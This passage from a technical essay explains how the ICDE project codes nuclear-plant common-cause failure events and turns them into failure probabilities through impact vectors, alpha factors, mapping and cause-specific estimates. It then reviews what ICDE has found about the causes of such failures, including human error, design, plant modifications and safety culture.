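AFRY's consistency checks can catch some mistakes. The ICDE Project also makes AFRY responsible for developing the coding format and supervising data collection, so the same company sees how all the members apply the rules. It can question a record if the analyst has coded a pump as degraded but the narrative describes it as seized. If the pump is described only as "found faulty", AFRY has little to check and has to ask the coordinator for more information.

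Some events do not fit a single root cause. In the grease example, someone wrote a bad procedure, someone else presumably approved it, and the plant missed a warning when generator 1 failed. The instructions don't settle which of these the analyst should choose. Under them, the analyst codes the "most basic" reason, but where every level of cause is common to the components, the analyst codes the one that is easiest to identify, which is often the most superficial. The analyst can explain the choice in a free-text field, and can use a general operational code if several operational coupling factors apply. A count of root causes across the database will still include only the chosen code.

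There is also no firm line between a CCF and a dependence that a PSA models explicitly. The guidelines give the example of feedwater pumps that stop working because steam leaks back through faulty check valves. Some PSAs include this sequence in the plant model, while others cover it in the CCF estimate. An analyst who takes the event from ICDE without checking the plant model could count it twice.

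The format is poorly suited to causes that spread beyond one group. If the same problem affects several plants, each plant gets its own record, with a comment linking them, so one design error can appear as several events. Failures that cross from one type of component to another fit even less well. ICDE has recently begun to collect them and has nine, but Chatri and colleagues list zero group-years of exposure for this category, so nobody can calculate a rate from these events.

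Analysts can disagree even with a full narrative and a suitable code, and the guidelines describe the reasons for calling something a CCF as subjective. In a separate study of safety culture, ICDE's analysts found that the amount of information varied considerably between events, and they began to record how certain they were of each judgement. They noted whether the event description stated a problem outright, an expert could infer it with confidence, it was very likely, or it had only some support.

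This helps a reader tell a well-supported judgement from a speculative one. It would not reveal an error that all the analysts share, and two analysts can both be sure and still choose different codes. In the ordinary event record, analysts can use the shared-cause factor to record doubt about whether the impairments share a cause. The 2011 format has no equivalent for doubt about what the root cause was, so an analyst who hesitated between human actions and an inadequate procedure enters the same single letter as one who had no doubt.

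## How pooled records become failure probabilities

In the invented grease event, two of a plant's four diesel generators failed to start, a third was sluggish and the fourth worked normally. A probabilistic safety assessment needs the probability that two, three or all four generators will fail together the next time the plant needs them. To estimate it, an analyst turns each event in the pool into a set of numbers, adds these up across events and adjusts the totals to the plant under study. The analyst's choices in these steps can easily change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

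### The impact vector

An impact vector lists the probabilities that exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on components would have failed if the plant had needed them during the event. To build one, the analyst weights each component by its coded condition: 1 for a complete failure, 0.5 for degraded, 0.1 for incipient and 0 for working. These weights come from NUREG/CR-6268, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to its own CCF database. Chatri and colleagues report that ICDE, which is preparing guidance on quantification, finds no grounds to recommend other values.

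The method treats each weight as the probability that the component would fail on a real demand. The weights in the grease event are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the only doubt is about generator 3:

exactly two fail: 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0) = 0.5

exactly three fail: 1 × 1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

The impact vector, with one entry for each number of failures from zero to four, is therefore (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). In the pooled totals, the event counts as half a double failure and half a triple failure.

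The 0.5 is a convention, since nobody has tested large numbers of slow generators to see whether half of them fail. Generator 3 received it even though it started within the time the plant's safety analysis allows. The same weight applies to a generator that is slightly slow and to one that barely turns over.

Small weights can also affect the count of complete failures. If the staff had replaced the valve on generator 4 as a precaution, the generator would have been coded as incipient, with a weight of 0.1. The vector would then give a probability of 0.05 that all four generators failed. Twenty such events would add as much to the count as one actual loss of all four.

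The analyst also converts the shared-cause and time factors to numbers (1 for high, 0.5 for medium and 0.1 for low) and multiplies the vector by both. Both are high in the grease event, so the vector stays the same. If generator 2 had failed on 7 April and the time factor had been medium, the vector would shrink to 0.25 for two failures and 0.25 for three. The analyst would count the other half of the event as 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.25 separate single failures. The expected number of failed generators is 2.5 in both cases, but fewer count as shared in the second.

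A complete CCF does not need these fractions. *Recent Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Johanson and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for events in which both factors are high, so each event counts as one complete failure.

Multiplying the weights assumes that the doubtful components would fail independently, which is an odd assumption for an event with a shared cause. If generator 4 had also been sluggish, multiplication would give a probability of 0.25 that all four would fail. But if the same grease was hardening in both valves, the two generators might well start or fail together, which would make the probability 0.5.

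*Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2022) describes a Nordic and German method that settles this by rule. (The data book, known as the C-book, gives analysts at Nordic plants CCF estimates based on ICDE records.) If more than one component failed completely, the method uses the most conservative assumption that the data allow. It is less conservative if at most one component failed completely and several have milder damage, because experts who judge such events are also less conservative. On average, its results are still more pessimistic than the experts'. The choice of assumption does not affect the grease event as it happened, because only one generator's condition was in doubt.

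### Alpha factors

The analyst adds up the impact vectors of all the events in the pool. Call the total for exactly k failures n_k. The independent failures from the population records go into n_1, and the analyst drops the entries for zero failures. The alpha factor for k is then the share of all failure events that involve exactly k components:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

where m is the size of the group. Take an invented pool of four-generator groups with 190 single failures, 6 double, 2 triple and 2 complete, or 200 failure events in all. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01.

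These are shares, so the analyst also needs Q_t, the total probability that any one generator fails on demand. Let it be 0.01. The probability that k particular generators fail together, and no others, depends on how the plants tested them. For staggered testing it is

Q_k = α_k × Q_t / C(m−1, k−1)

and for non-staggered testing, where the plant tests the whole group at once, it is

Q_k = k × α_k × Q_t / [C(m−1, k−1) × α_t], with α_t = α_1 + 2α_2 + … + mα_m

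C(m−1, k−1) is the number of sets of k−1 other generators in the group that could fail along with a given generator. With four generators and k = 2, it is 3, because any one of the other three could fail with it.

The staggered formula follows the plant's test routine, in which each scheduled test involves one generator and staff check the others only if it fails. One test in 100 finds a failure, and 1 in 100 of those failures involves all four generators, so all four fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If the generators failed independently, the probability would be 0.01 to the fourth power, or 1 in 100 million.

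When the plant tests all four generators together, the calculation uses individual generator failures instead. The 200 events contain 190 + 12 + 6 + 8 = 216 individual failures, of which 8 belong to complete CCFs. A generator that fails therefore has a 3.7% chance of being part of a complete CCF, and the probability of losing all four is 0.01 × 0.037, or 1 in 2,700.

| Number of generators that fail | Share of events (α) | Staggered testing | Non-staggered testing | If independent |
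|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0.95 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 26 |
| Exactly 2 | 0.03 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Exactly 3 | 0.01 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
| All 4 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 100 million |

The two testing columns cover any set of generators of that size but leave out coincidences between separate events. Under staggered testing, including them nearly doubles the probability of losing exactly two generators but adds only about 1% to the probability of losing all four.

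The plant's design determines which rows matter. If one generator is enough, the plant loses power only in the case shown in the last row. If the plant needs two, it also loses power when three fail, which happens on about 1 demand in 4,000 under staggered testing. If failures were independent, this would happen on 1 demand in 250,000.

These estimates depend on very few events. If complete failures occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. The staggered-testing estimate of the probability of losing all four generators could then be from 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800. Even the lower end is more than a thousand times the probability if the generators failed independently. Adding the grease event to this pool would raise the share of triple failures by about a quarter, mostly because of the 0.5 assigned to a generator that started.

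### Shares or rates

Alpha factors are popular partly because an analyst can calculate them from failure counts alone, without knowing the number of start attempts for each generator. But single failures make up most of the denominator, and a National Coordinator who lacks the actual count can enter an estimate. If the invented pool actually had 95 single failures instead of 190, the share of complete failures would be 0.019, almost double.

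A more basic problem is that the model ties the probability of shared failures to that of ordinary ones. Suppose a plant fits better fuel filters and cuts each generator's failure probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. An analyst who keeps the same alpha factors will conclude that the probability of losing all four generators has also fallen fivefold, even though better filters don't prevent failures caused by a bad grease procedure.

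Håkansson and Johanson therefore warn against combining generic alpha factors with a plant's own failure rate, because this can seriously underestimate how often an event disables a whole group. They prefer to estimate the rate of shared failures directly from the group-years of observation. The C-book also lists alpha factors because RiskSpectrum, a common program for safety assessments, requires them as input, but it lists them with the generic single-failure rates from which they were derived.

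In a group of four diesels, the C-book's average rate for all four failing to start is 1.33 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about once in 860 group-years. The rate for exactly three failing, summed over the four possible sets of three, is slightly lower. This would be very strange if the diesels failed independently, but it makes sense if the usual cause is something the whole group shares.

The analyst turns the rate into a probability by multiplying it by the average time a failure stays hidden. If the plant tests all the generators together every four weeks, that time is two weeks, so the probability is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 22,000. Each diesel fails to start on about 1 demand in 230, so the probability would be 1 in 2.7 billion if their failures were independent. Staggered tests reduce the probability because the plant finds a shared fault sooner, provided the staff check the other generators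 when one fails.

### Groups of different sizes

A plant with two generators can't use a four-generator event as it stands. Converting it is called mapping, and mapping down to a smaller group is fairly safe. The analyst treats the plant's two generators as a random pair from the four. If exactly two of the four failed, one of the six possible pairs contains both failures. If three failed, three of the six pairs do. The grease event has a probability of 0.5 for each case, so the chance that both generators in the smaller plant would have failed is

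0.5 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 3/6 = 1/3

There is also a 58% chance that one would have failed and an 8% chance that neither would.

Mapping up is harder because the analyst has to guess what would have happened to generators the plant did not have. Suppose a plant with two generators lost both. In a plant with four, the same cause might have disabled two, three or four of them. The usual method assigns each additional generator a probability ρ of failing, unless the analyst judges that the event was a "lethal shock", which disables every component exposed to it.

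| Assumption about the two extra generators | Exactly 2 fail | Exactly 3 fail | All 4 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ρ = 0.9 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Lethal shock | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The same record can thus count as one-hundredth of a complete failure or as a whole one. Chatri and colleagues require analysts who map up to assess whether each event includes a lethal shock. The event description sometimes helps. Dirty air from sandblasting would probably have damaged every generator that drew it in, however many there were, whereas one maintenance crew's mistake might not have affected a machine that another crew serviced. But when every component in a group failed, there is no working one as evidence that the cause could leave some undamaged, so the record alone is often not enough to decide.

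Analysts can also try to estimate ρ better. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a new process for this in an appendix. The C-book instead makes separate estimates for most group sizes, which avoids guessing about hypothetical machines but leaves fewer events for each estimate. For level sensors and circuit breakers, it maps records from groups of six down to groups of four.

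### Whether the plants are comparable

Pooling events from many plants makes sense only if the plants have similar failure rates. ICDE's overall average of about one event per 100 group-years would be a poor estimate for almost any particular machine, since the project's totals give one event per 18 group-years for diesels and one per 290 for heat exchangers. Similar differences within a single component type are harder to see.

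Suppose half of the diesel groups in a pool have a complete failure once per 100 group-years and the other half once per 500. The members observe 6,000 group-years, evenly divided between the two halves, and see the expected 36 failures. The pooled estimate is one per 167 group-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 240 to one per 120. Neither half has a rate inside that interval, and more data would narrow it around the pooled average. Analysts call this difference in rates between groups statistical inhomogeneity.

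Besides design and maintenance, Chatri and colleagues list manufacture, quality management, operation, monitoring and especially national regulation as possible causes. Different reporting rules can also make equally reliable machines seem to differ in reliability.

The obvious remedy is to split the data into sets of similar plants, which NEA advises as long as each set still has enough events. It does not specify how many are enough. The C-book uses only Swedish, Finnish and German records for diesels, but for batteries it adds records from all ICDE countries because the Nordic and German events had so little impact. Both decisions are sensible, but another analyst could reasonably make different ones.

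The differences between the C-book's two editions show roughly how stable such estimates are. The second edition, published in 2021, had about twice as much data as the first, from 2016. Its rate for losing all four diesels was about 20% lower, and its rates for check valves were 50 to 70% lower. For circuit breakers, the rate of exactly two out of four failing fell by half, while the rate of three failing rose by half. Some of these changes may come from regrouping the data and some from real improvement, but a safety assessment that used the older check-valve figures would have overstated those failure rates by a factor of two to three.

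### What to discard

Analysts also have to remove records that do not apply to the plant they are studying. Chatri and colleagues describe what ICDE's guidance asks of them:

- Discard events outside the plant model's component boundaries, and make a separate estimate for any equipment that the model includes but ICDE does not.
- Identify populations and events that do not apply to the plant because of differences such as design or maintenance, and leave them out.
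- Account for the variation that remains by widening the uncertainty.

The second rule has to cover both the failures and the years without failures. Suppose a quarter of the diesels in a pool have a cooling system that the analyst's plant does not use, and these diesels contributed a quarter of the complete failures and a quarter of the group-years. If the analyst discards both, the estimated rate correctly stays the same, because the two kinds of diesel are equally reliable, but discarding only the failures would wrongly lower it by a quarter.

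Engineers can be tempted to reject events from other plants, because they can nearly always find a reason why the same accident could not happen at their own. If a pool contains two complete failures, rejecting one cuts the estimate in half. NEA recommends that a team review each event. This should catch careless exclusions, but a team from one company may share the same confidence in its procedures. An analyst could also publish the estimate with and without the rejected events, so that readers can see how much they change it.

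### ICDE's trial calculations

ICDE has tried out its data on emergency diesel generators and centrifugal pumps. Chatri and colleagues report that analysts had to discard some populations and events, and that some data sets had significant statistical inhomogeneity. The point estimates were still similar to those in other published sources.

That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. One comparison source, the C-book, takes its estimates from ICDE records, and Håkansson and Johanson, who wrote it, also helped to write the ICDE paper. The other, a German data collection, probably includes some of the same German events as ICDE. Two calculations from overlapping records should give similar results if done correctly, and an error in the records, such as a country's missing failures, would affect both. Similar averages can also hide large differences between plants, as in the example with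 two kinds of diesel.

A comparison by Håkansson and Johanson is more informative because it includes American estimates, which come from different plants. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021) is a recent edition of the American estimates, based on the US regulator's own database. Håkansson and Johanson used the 2015 edition and compared the probability that diesels fail to start. The Nordic, German and American results were within a factor of ten of each other. The C-book's values lay between the other two for exactly two diesels failing and for all four failing, and slightly below both for exactly three.

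The comparison needed assumptions because the American source publishes only alpha factors and the German one only probabilities. Håkansson and Johanson converted the American alpha factors into probabilities using a Nordic failure rate and a four-week test interval. The result therefore compares how failures divide between single and multiple events in the two fleets, but not how often American and Nordic diesels fail on their own.

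Whether a tenfold uncertainty is acceptable depends on the decision. It is small compared with the error from assuming that failures are independent, which is a factor of about 100,000 for four diesel generators. But if losing all the generators is a plant's main route to an accident, a tenfold uncertainty in that probability makes the accident frequency almost as uncertain. That could determine whether the plant needs another source of power.

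Member countries have used the data in their assessments for some time. *Estimation of the Alpha Factor Parameters for the Emergency Diesel Generators*, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, applied ICDE records to the diesels at Ulchin Unit 3. Most Korean assessments had used generic values until then, although an American engineering standard called for plant-specific information. ICDE's forthcoming guidance is mainly for members, but outsiders could follow the same method if they found their own records.

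### Estimating by cause

An ordinary alpha factor averages over all causes. It therefore understates the chance that a neighboring pump will also fail when debris has blocked the first pump's cooling water, and overstates that chance when a small part inside the first pump broke at random. The causal alpha factor method estimates a separate alpha factor for each cause. Idaho National Laboratory proposed it in 2021, and Ma, Atwood and Schroeder provided starting estimates for each group of causes that year.

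According to *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026), the method was originally meant to help the US regulator grade the seriousness of an operator's failings. After an incident the cause is often known, and the regulator wants to know how likely the backup was to fail too. The method sorts causes into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. The ordinary alpha factor is the average of the cause-specific ones, weighted by each cause's share of the failures. For example, if a tenth of failures have a cause that disables both pumps 11% of the time, and the rest have causes that do so 1% of the time, the average is 2%.

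The share of failures that take out both components in a pair can vary greatly by cause. In American records from 2006 to 2020, it is 0.219 for extreme environmental stress, one of the causes in the environment group, and 0.0205 for all causes together.

Wishart and colleagues work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, and for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. The industry they serve has an interest in how the regulator grades incidents, but anybody could check most of their objections against the data. The most serious is that dividing a small number of events among five causes leaves very few in each group. The error factor, usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, is above 20 for about a quarter of the published entries and above 10,000 for 5%. Wishart and colleagues would treat any entry with an error factor above 20 as undetermined and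 ask experts for an estimate instead.

By that standard, some of the ordinary estimates are also doubtful. The C-book's figures for diesels that fail to start imply error factors of about 19 for losing all four, 34 for losing both in a group of two, and 108 for losing a particular pair out of four. Data are already scarce, and splitting them by cause makes the shortage worse.

To handle sparse data, the American method starts with a prior, a distribution based on a broader set of failures, and updates it with the events for the specific component and cause. When there are very few events, the result stays close to the prior. A table's estimate for human errors in one type of valve, for example, may therefore be based mostly on data from other equipment.

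Splitting events by cause can also change the total probability. Håkansson and Johanson divided the C-book's diesel events into design problems and human errors and estimated each set separately. Their two probabilities that all four diesels fail to start add up to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ from the undivided data. The events were the same, so the increase of about a third presumably came from estimating two rates with less data for each. The causal method includes a normalisation step to bring its results back into line with the ordinary alpha factors.

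The American database allows only one cause per failure, and analysts usually enter the most readily identifiable one. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from NUREG/CR-6268 in which a pump fails because of humidity from a steam leak. Maintenance staff had not sealed the pump's control cabinet properly, so better maintenance might have prevented the failure, but entering humidity as the cause puts it in the environment group. Although an ordinary alpha factor counts the event whatever its label, in the causal method the label determines which estimate the event changes.

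The cause labels are also inconsistent. For one shared failure, the American database lists an installation error as the cause, but the records for the two components that failed list an inadequate procedure. Failures with an unknown cause also distort the estimates. Only 2 shared failures have that code, compared with about 438 independent ones, probably because analysts investigate shared failures more thoroughly. If many of those independent failures actually had environmental causes, for example, they are missing from the environmental group's denominator, and its alpha factor is too high.

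Wishart and colleagues suggest dropping extreme environmental stress from CCF estimates. Debris in a cooling-water intake can disable the pumps and shut down the reactor at the same time, so they would model the pump failures as a consequence of the debris. This is better where the analyst can build such a model, because an alpha factor would spread the risk evenly over every kind of shutdown, including those where the intake water is clean.

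They also propose four new cause groups (design, component, maintenance and operations) and would let one failure belong to several. If a part wore out and an inspection should have caught the wear, the failure could count as half component and half maintenance. This describes the event more accurately, but choosing the halves would take as much judgement as choosing 0.5 for a degraded generator.

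The causal method has no direct use in ordinary safety assessments at present, since most plant models do not divide a pump's failure probability by cause. If members wanted to try the method, ICDE's larger pool could ease the shortage of events. But an ICDE record also has room for only one root cause. To assign several, analysts would have to review 2,197 events, some described in very little detail. They would also need causes for the independent failures, and ICDE's population records list only the totals for these.

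## What ICDE has found about the causes of common-cause failures

ICDE's main conclusion about the causes of common-cause failures is that mistakes in designing and running plants matter more than manufacturing defects. Analysts have to infer causes from event descriptions of uneven quality, so causes are harder to establish than failure rates. Event counts alone show that emergency diesel generators suffer common-cause failures more often than any other component ICDE has observed for a long time.

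### Which components fail together most often

This table gives the events and group-years that Chatri and colleagues count for each component. The last two columns are the group-years divided by the number of events and by the number of complete CCFs.

| Component | Events | Complete CCFs | Partial CCFs | Group-years | Group-years per event | Group-years per complete CCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
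| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 44 | 40,242 | 87 | 840 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 21 | 7,259 | 18 | 200 |
| Safety and relief valves | 306 | 22 | 44 | 17,437 | 57 | 790 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 37 | 32,497 | 160 | 3,200 |
| Control rods and drives | 189 | 4 | 27 | 7,780 | 41 | 1,900 |
| Level measurement | 178 | 10 | 32 | 11,620 | 65 | 1,200 |
| Check valves | 124 | 15 | 26 | 25,048 | 200 | 1,700 |
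| Circuit breakers | 121 | 7 | 29 | 26,467 | 220 | 3,800 |
| Batteries | 94 | 5 | 2 | 6,363 | 68 | 1,300 |
| Heat exchangers | 59 | 4 | 1 | 16,997 | 290 | 4,200 |
| Five other types | 72 | 12 | 4 | about 17,700 | – | – |
| All | 2,197 | 173 | 267 | 209,430 | 95 | 1,200 |

Centrifugal pumps have the most events mainly because ICDE has observed so many groups of them. Diesels have almost five times as many events per group-year and about four times as many complete CCFs. Control rods have the second-highest event rate. (The five other types include digital instrumentation and control, whose apparent rate is higher than the diesels' but comes from only 59 group-years.)

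Part of the reason is probably that each diesel needs fuel, cooling water, lubricating oil and starting air. ICDE has reviewed 224 diesel events in detail. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Summary of Phase VIII of the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange Project* (2025), faults in the systems that supply them were the most common kind, and many involved cooling water or fuel.

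The rate of complete CCFs also depends on the size of the group. A plant may have only two or four diesels, but a reactor has dozens of control rods, and all of them would have to fail for a CCF to be complete. This probably explains why only 4 of the 189 control-rod events are complete. The low number offers limited reassurance, because a reactor needs a minimum number of working rods to shut down and could have too few even if some still work.

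Even the count of complete CCFs has been revised. *Recent Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Brück, Johanson and colleagues, 2018) lists 51 complete pump failures in the database as of November 2017. By February 2022 the members had added 45 pump events, but the number of complete ones had dropped to 47. The counts for four other component types also fell. At least 14 of the 161 events that ICDE classed as complete in 2017 were therefore no longer classed that way, presumably because coordinators reviewed the coding.

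### Human error, design and manufacturing

Averaged over all components, almost 60% of complete CCFs involve human failure, which includes inadequate procedures, insufficient maintenance, and mistakes by plant staff and contractors. More broadly, the Nuclear Energy Agency concludes that people's actions and design errors seem to lead to complete CCFs more often than poor manufacturing does. Chatri and colleagues repeated this conclusion in 2026 without the qualifier "seems".

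Outsiders cannot check the comparison with manufacturing. ICDE has a single cause code for inadequate design, manufacture or construction, so a drawing error and a bad casting get the same code. Analysts who read the full descriptions can often tell the two apart, but the summary gives no percentage for manufacturing defects alone. The conclusion is plausible, since a plant's own staff can leave a whole group of machines in the same wrong state in one afternoon, but I would treat it as the judgement of people who know the records well rather than as a measurement.

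Design errors account for a large share of the milder events. Inadequate design, manufacture or construction was the most frequent cause of the 224 diesel events, but a higher proportion of the events caused by how a plant operated its diesels were severe. Design is also the most common root cause of events that affect more than one system, but inadequate procedures are the most common cause of the severe ones.

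Timing may explain this. A part that is too weak for its job will probably wear out sooner in one generator than in another, so the plant can inspect the rest when the first one breaks. But if a procedure specifies the wrong valve position, every generator is out of action as soon as the crew finishes the procedure.

### Diesel failures that reached every generator

ICDE examined the role of timing more closely in a study of diesel events that affected a whole group. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Workshop on the Collection and Analysis of Emergency Diesel Generator Common-Cause Failures*, analysts selected every diesel event in which no exposed generator was coded "working". They found 142 or 143 events (the NEA uses both figures), including many in which the generators had only minor damage. In one complete CCF, deformed strainers let in fish that plugged the cooling-water system.

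For each event, the analysts asked what had prevented a complete failure, or what could have prevented one. They also assigned the event to one or more of six areas where the plant could improve. This table uses the counts and examples from Kreuser and Johanson, and its percentages are out of 142 events.

| Area for improvement | Events | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance or testing | 61 | 43% | Staff replaced the governors, which control engine speed, incorrectly |
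| Design of the component | 51 | 36% | Cooling pipes and three-way valves had poor designs |
| Management of the plant | 29 | 20% | A manufacturer did not explain how far to tighten a lock-nut |
| Design of the system or site | 15 | 11% | Rain leaked into a diesel building and corroded cooling pipes |
| Surveillance | 15 | 11% | Corrosion blocked the tubes of a heat exchanger |
| Operation | 10 | 7% | Iron in well water left deposits on a heat exchanger, and the engine overheated |

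The published share for maintenance and testing is 34%, because Kreuser and Johanson divide by all 181 assignments rather than by the number of events. This is the correct share of assignments, but it understates the share of events that better maintenance or testing might have prevented.

The analysts' most common answer to the question about prevention, given for 23% of the events, was that the failure developed slowly enough for the plant to find it before every generator failed. Kreuser and Johanson take this as a sign that plants have a good chance of catching diesel failures in time. The analysts had no answer for another 25% of the events.

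Both results are hard to generalise because the study excludes any event in which a defence kept even one generator in perfect condition. The invented grease event described earlier would not qualify, because generator 4's mechanic had used the old grease. The study therefore leaves out some of the best evidence about what protects a generator when its neighbours fail. The selection rule also favours slow damage, because damage that has impaired all the generators but left some running has probably developed gradually.

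### Modifications, tests and maintenance errors

A plant that modifies all its redundant equipment at once loses the protection that gradual failure provides. To study this, ICDE's analysts searched about 1,700 records for words such as "modification", "backfit" and "renewal". They discarded events in which a modification was only the remedy. Changes to the plant had caused the remaining 53 events.

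The Nuclear Energy Agency reports that 12 of the 53 events (23%) were complete CCFs, compared with about 9% of the whole database at the time. In another 18 events, every component had some damage but none had failed completely. One of the complete CCFs happened because the design of a system's control logic was incomplete. Both pumps started without lubricating oil, which damaged their bearings.

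Inadequate design, manufacture or construction caused 8 of the 12 complete failures, so here most of the severe events did not have operational causes. Among the complete and partial CCFs, the most common changes were to instrumentation and control. Several involved protective devices, such as relays that stop a machine to prevent damage. Incorrect settings can make these devices stop a whole group of healthy machines.

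With only 53 events, the 95% confidence interval for the share of complete failures runs from about 13% to 36%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from 9%. The keyword search could explain some of it, because serious failures probably get longer descriptions, which are more likely to contain one of the keywords. The study also doesn't count modifications that went well, so a plant cannot use it to estimate the risk of its next modification.

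The NEA's main advice is to modify one train during an annual outage and leave the others unchanged until that train has been through a year of tests and maintenance. One of the 53 events suggests how this can help. Heat gummed up the lubricant in three safety and relief valves, and the only valve that failed completely was the one with a new lubricant that the plant had not tested under the right conditions. If the modification corrects a real fault, however, the other trains keep that fault for another year.

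Waiting a year helps only if tests can reveal the problem. A separate study covers 59 events in which routine tests could not find the fault, and the NEA attributes 58% of them to deficient procedures. In one complete CCF described in the NEA's phase VIII summary, a plant replaced both transmitters that measured the water level in a tank but did not update the calibration procedure, so neither could monitor the level correctly. The functional test missed this because staff only simulated draining the tank. Actually draining it could have revealed the error.

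Brück and colleagues sort the inadequacies into overlapping categories:

- 30 events involved poor quality assurance of tests, maintenance or modifications, for example a test procedure that nobody had checked for completeness.
- In 18, staff did not properly verify that equipment worked after a job, usually maintenance.
- In 10, the test did not cover all the relevant aspects of the system.
- In 9, the problem was how staff performed the test.
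- In 5, the test left out certain operating modes or conditions.

The analysts found no event that resulted from testing too rarely, but the study includes only faults that the existing tests could not find at any interval, so it can't show whether test intervals matter for other faults. Many failure probabilities are calculated on the assumption that the next test will reveal a hidden failure, which is false for the faults in this study. If only an annual overhaul can reveal a failure, it stays hidden for 26 weeks on average, instead of the two weeks in the earlier diesel calculation.

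Mistakes can also leave equipment disabled long before anyone needs it. PSA analysts call these pre-initiator human failures because they happen before the event that starts an accident. ICDE studied 51 of them, all complete CCFs, a number equal to about a third of the 160 complete CCFs in the database in early 2022. In one failure of this general kind, an error in a test procedure disabled the automatic start of every emergency diesel while the plant was testing a different emergency power supply. The staff knew the equipment well and noticed the problem quickly.

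About 55% of the 51 failures had gone undetected for months or for an unknown time, and eight came to light when the equipment was actually needed. Maintenance most often led to the failures, followed by routine testing.

The Nuclear Energy Agency gives deficient procedures as the root cause of about 75% of these events. This figure depends heavily on how ICDE defines a root cause. In these later studies, analysts derive the root cause by combining three codes: the immediate cause, the coupling factor and the corrective action. By immediate cause alone, procedures account for 24% of the events and human actions for 26%.

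The corrective action reflects how the plant chose to respond as much as it reflects the failure. If a mechanic ignores a correct instruction and the plant responds by adding a second signature to the form, that response counts towards a procedural root cause even though the original procedure was adequate. Tightening procedures was the most common remedy in this study and is probably one of the cheapest. The 75% may therefore overstate how many of the procedures were wrong.

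### Failures that spread beyond one group

The same procedure or design often serves more than one reactor. ICDE's study of multi-reactor sites covers 87 multi-unit events, which analysts assembled from 192 ordinary event records. In one case, two reactors shared a pair of diesel generators, and air trapped in the governor system made the generators vibrate and run in a degraded state.

Deficient design was the root cause of nearly 60% of the 87 multi-unit events. An identical design linked the units in 27 of the 87, and organisational factors, mainly shared test and maintenance procedures, linked them in 17. Only 10 events involved a shared structure or system, such as a water-intake channel, but these accounted for 4 of the 9 complete multi-unit failures. The numbers are small, but they suggest that sharing a structure or system is more dangerous than having similar designs or procedures,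 perhaps because identical machines can still fail at different times.

Some causes affect more than one system in a plant. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Intersystem Common Cause Failure Events* covers 25 such cases from about 1,800 events. In one, engineers modifying the start logic of the auxiliary feedwater system made an error that kept all the pumps in the component cooling system from starting. Equipment for both systems was in the same electrical cubicle, and separate drawings for the two systems would have prevented the mistake.

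These events also show a limit of diversity, the practice of using different types of equipment for the same purpose. Two different pumps may rely on the same model of circuit breaker, and a fault in that breaker model can stop both pumps. The NEA estimates that roughly 2% of complete CCFs affect more than one system, and most plant models do not include such links between systems.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Operational Experience on Common-Cause Failures due to External Environmental Factors* covers 64 events from 1977 to 2015 involving factors outside a plant's control, such as weather, debris and marine life. The events mostly affected pumps, diesels and heat exchangers. In about 31% of them, the main root cause was a design that did not cope with foreseeable conditions, and in an equal share it was a condition that nobody had foreseen. Marine growth usually builds up slowly enough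 for cleaning and flow measurements to help, but heavy debris is hard to keep out. Only one event concerns earthquakes, and it involves a suspected weakness rather than an actual earthquake, so ICDE provides almost no evidence about how redundant equipment would survive one.

### Safety culture and ageing

ICDE's analysts noticed in earlier workshops that many events seemed to reflect poor safety culture. They use the term for both formal management systems and informal matters, such as whether staff follow rules and question what looks wrong. Chatri and colleagues describe a study of 142 events, about 7% of the database, which the analysts picked because the records showed some sign of such problems.

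The analysts compared each event with a list of attributes of a good safety culture and noted which ones were missing. They gave each deficit a weight based on the four degrees of certainty described earlier:

| Certainty | Basis | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The event description states the problem | 1 |
| High | The expert cannot reasonably imagine the event without it | 1 |
| Medium | Very likely, but another cause is possible | 0.5 |
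| Low | The record gives some support | 0.1 |

An event's score is the sum of its weights. If the description states one deficit outright, makes another very likely and gives slight support to two more, the score is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.7. About 100 events scored above 0.7, and 12 scored above 3.2, which requires at least four deficits. Poor work planning was the most common deficit, followed by a lack of individual responsibility.

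About 77% of the events had human actions by plant staff or inadequate procedures as their coded cause. This is not very surprising, because analysts chose the events for signs of bad management and careless work. The set also can't show how common poor safety culture is, because a short event description might leave out evidence of it. The score therefore partly depends on how much the plant wrote down, and a plant that investigates itself honestly could easily score worse than one that submits a very short report.

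Hindsight is another difficulty, because the experts knew that several components had failed, and that knowledge can make an ordinary lapse in planning look like a symptom of a deeper problem. To show that poor safety culture causes CCFs, someone would have to rate plants by the same criteria before any CCF occurred and include plants that never had one. Chatri and colleagues themselves caution that identifying a cultural problem with confidence requires a systemic pattern rather than a single rare event.

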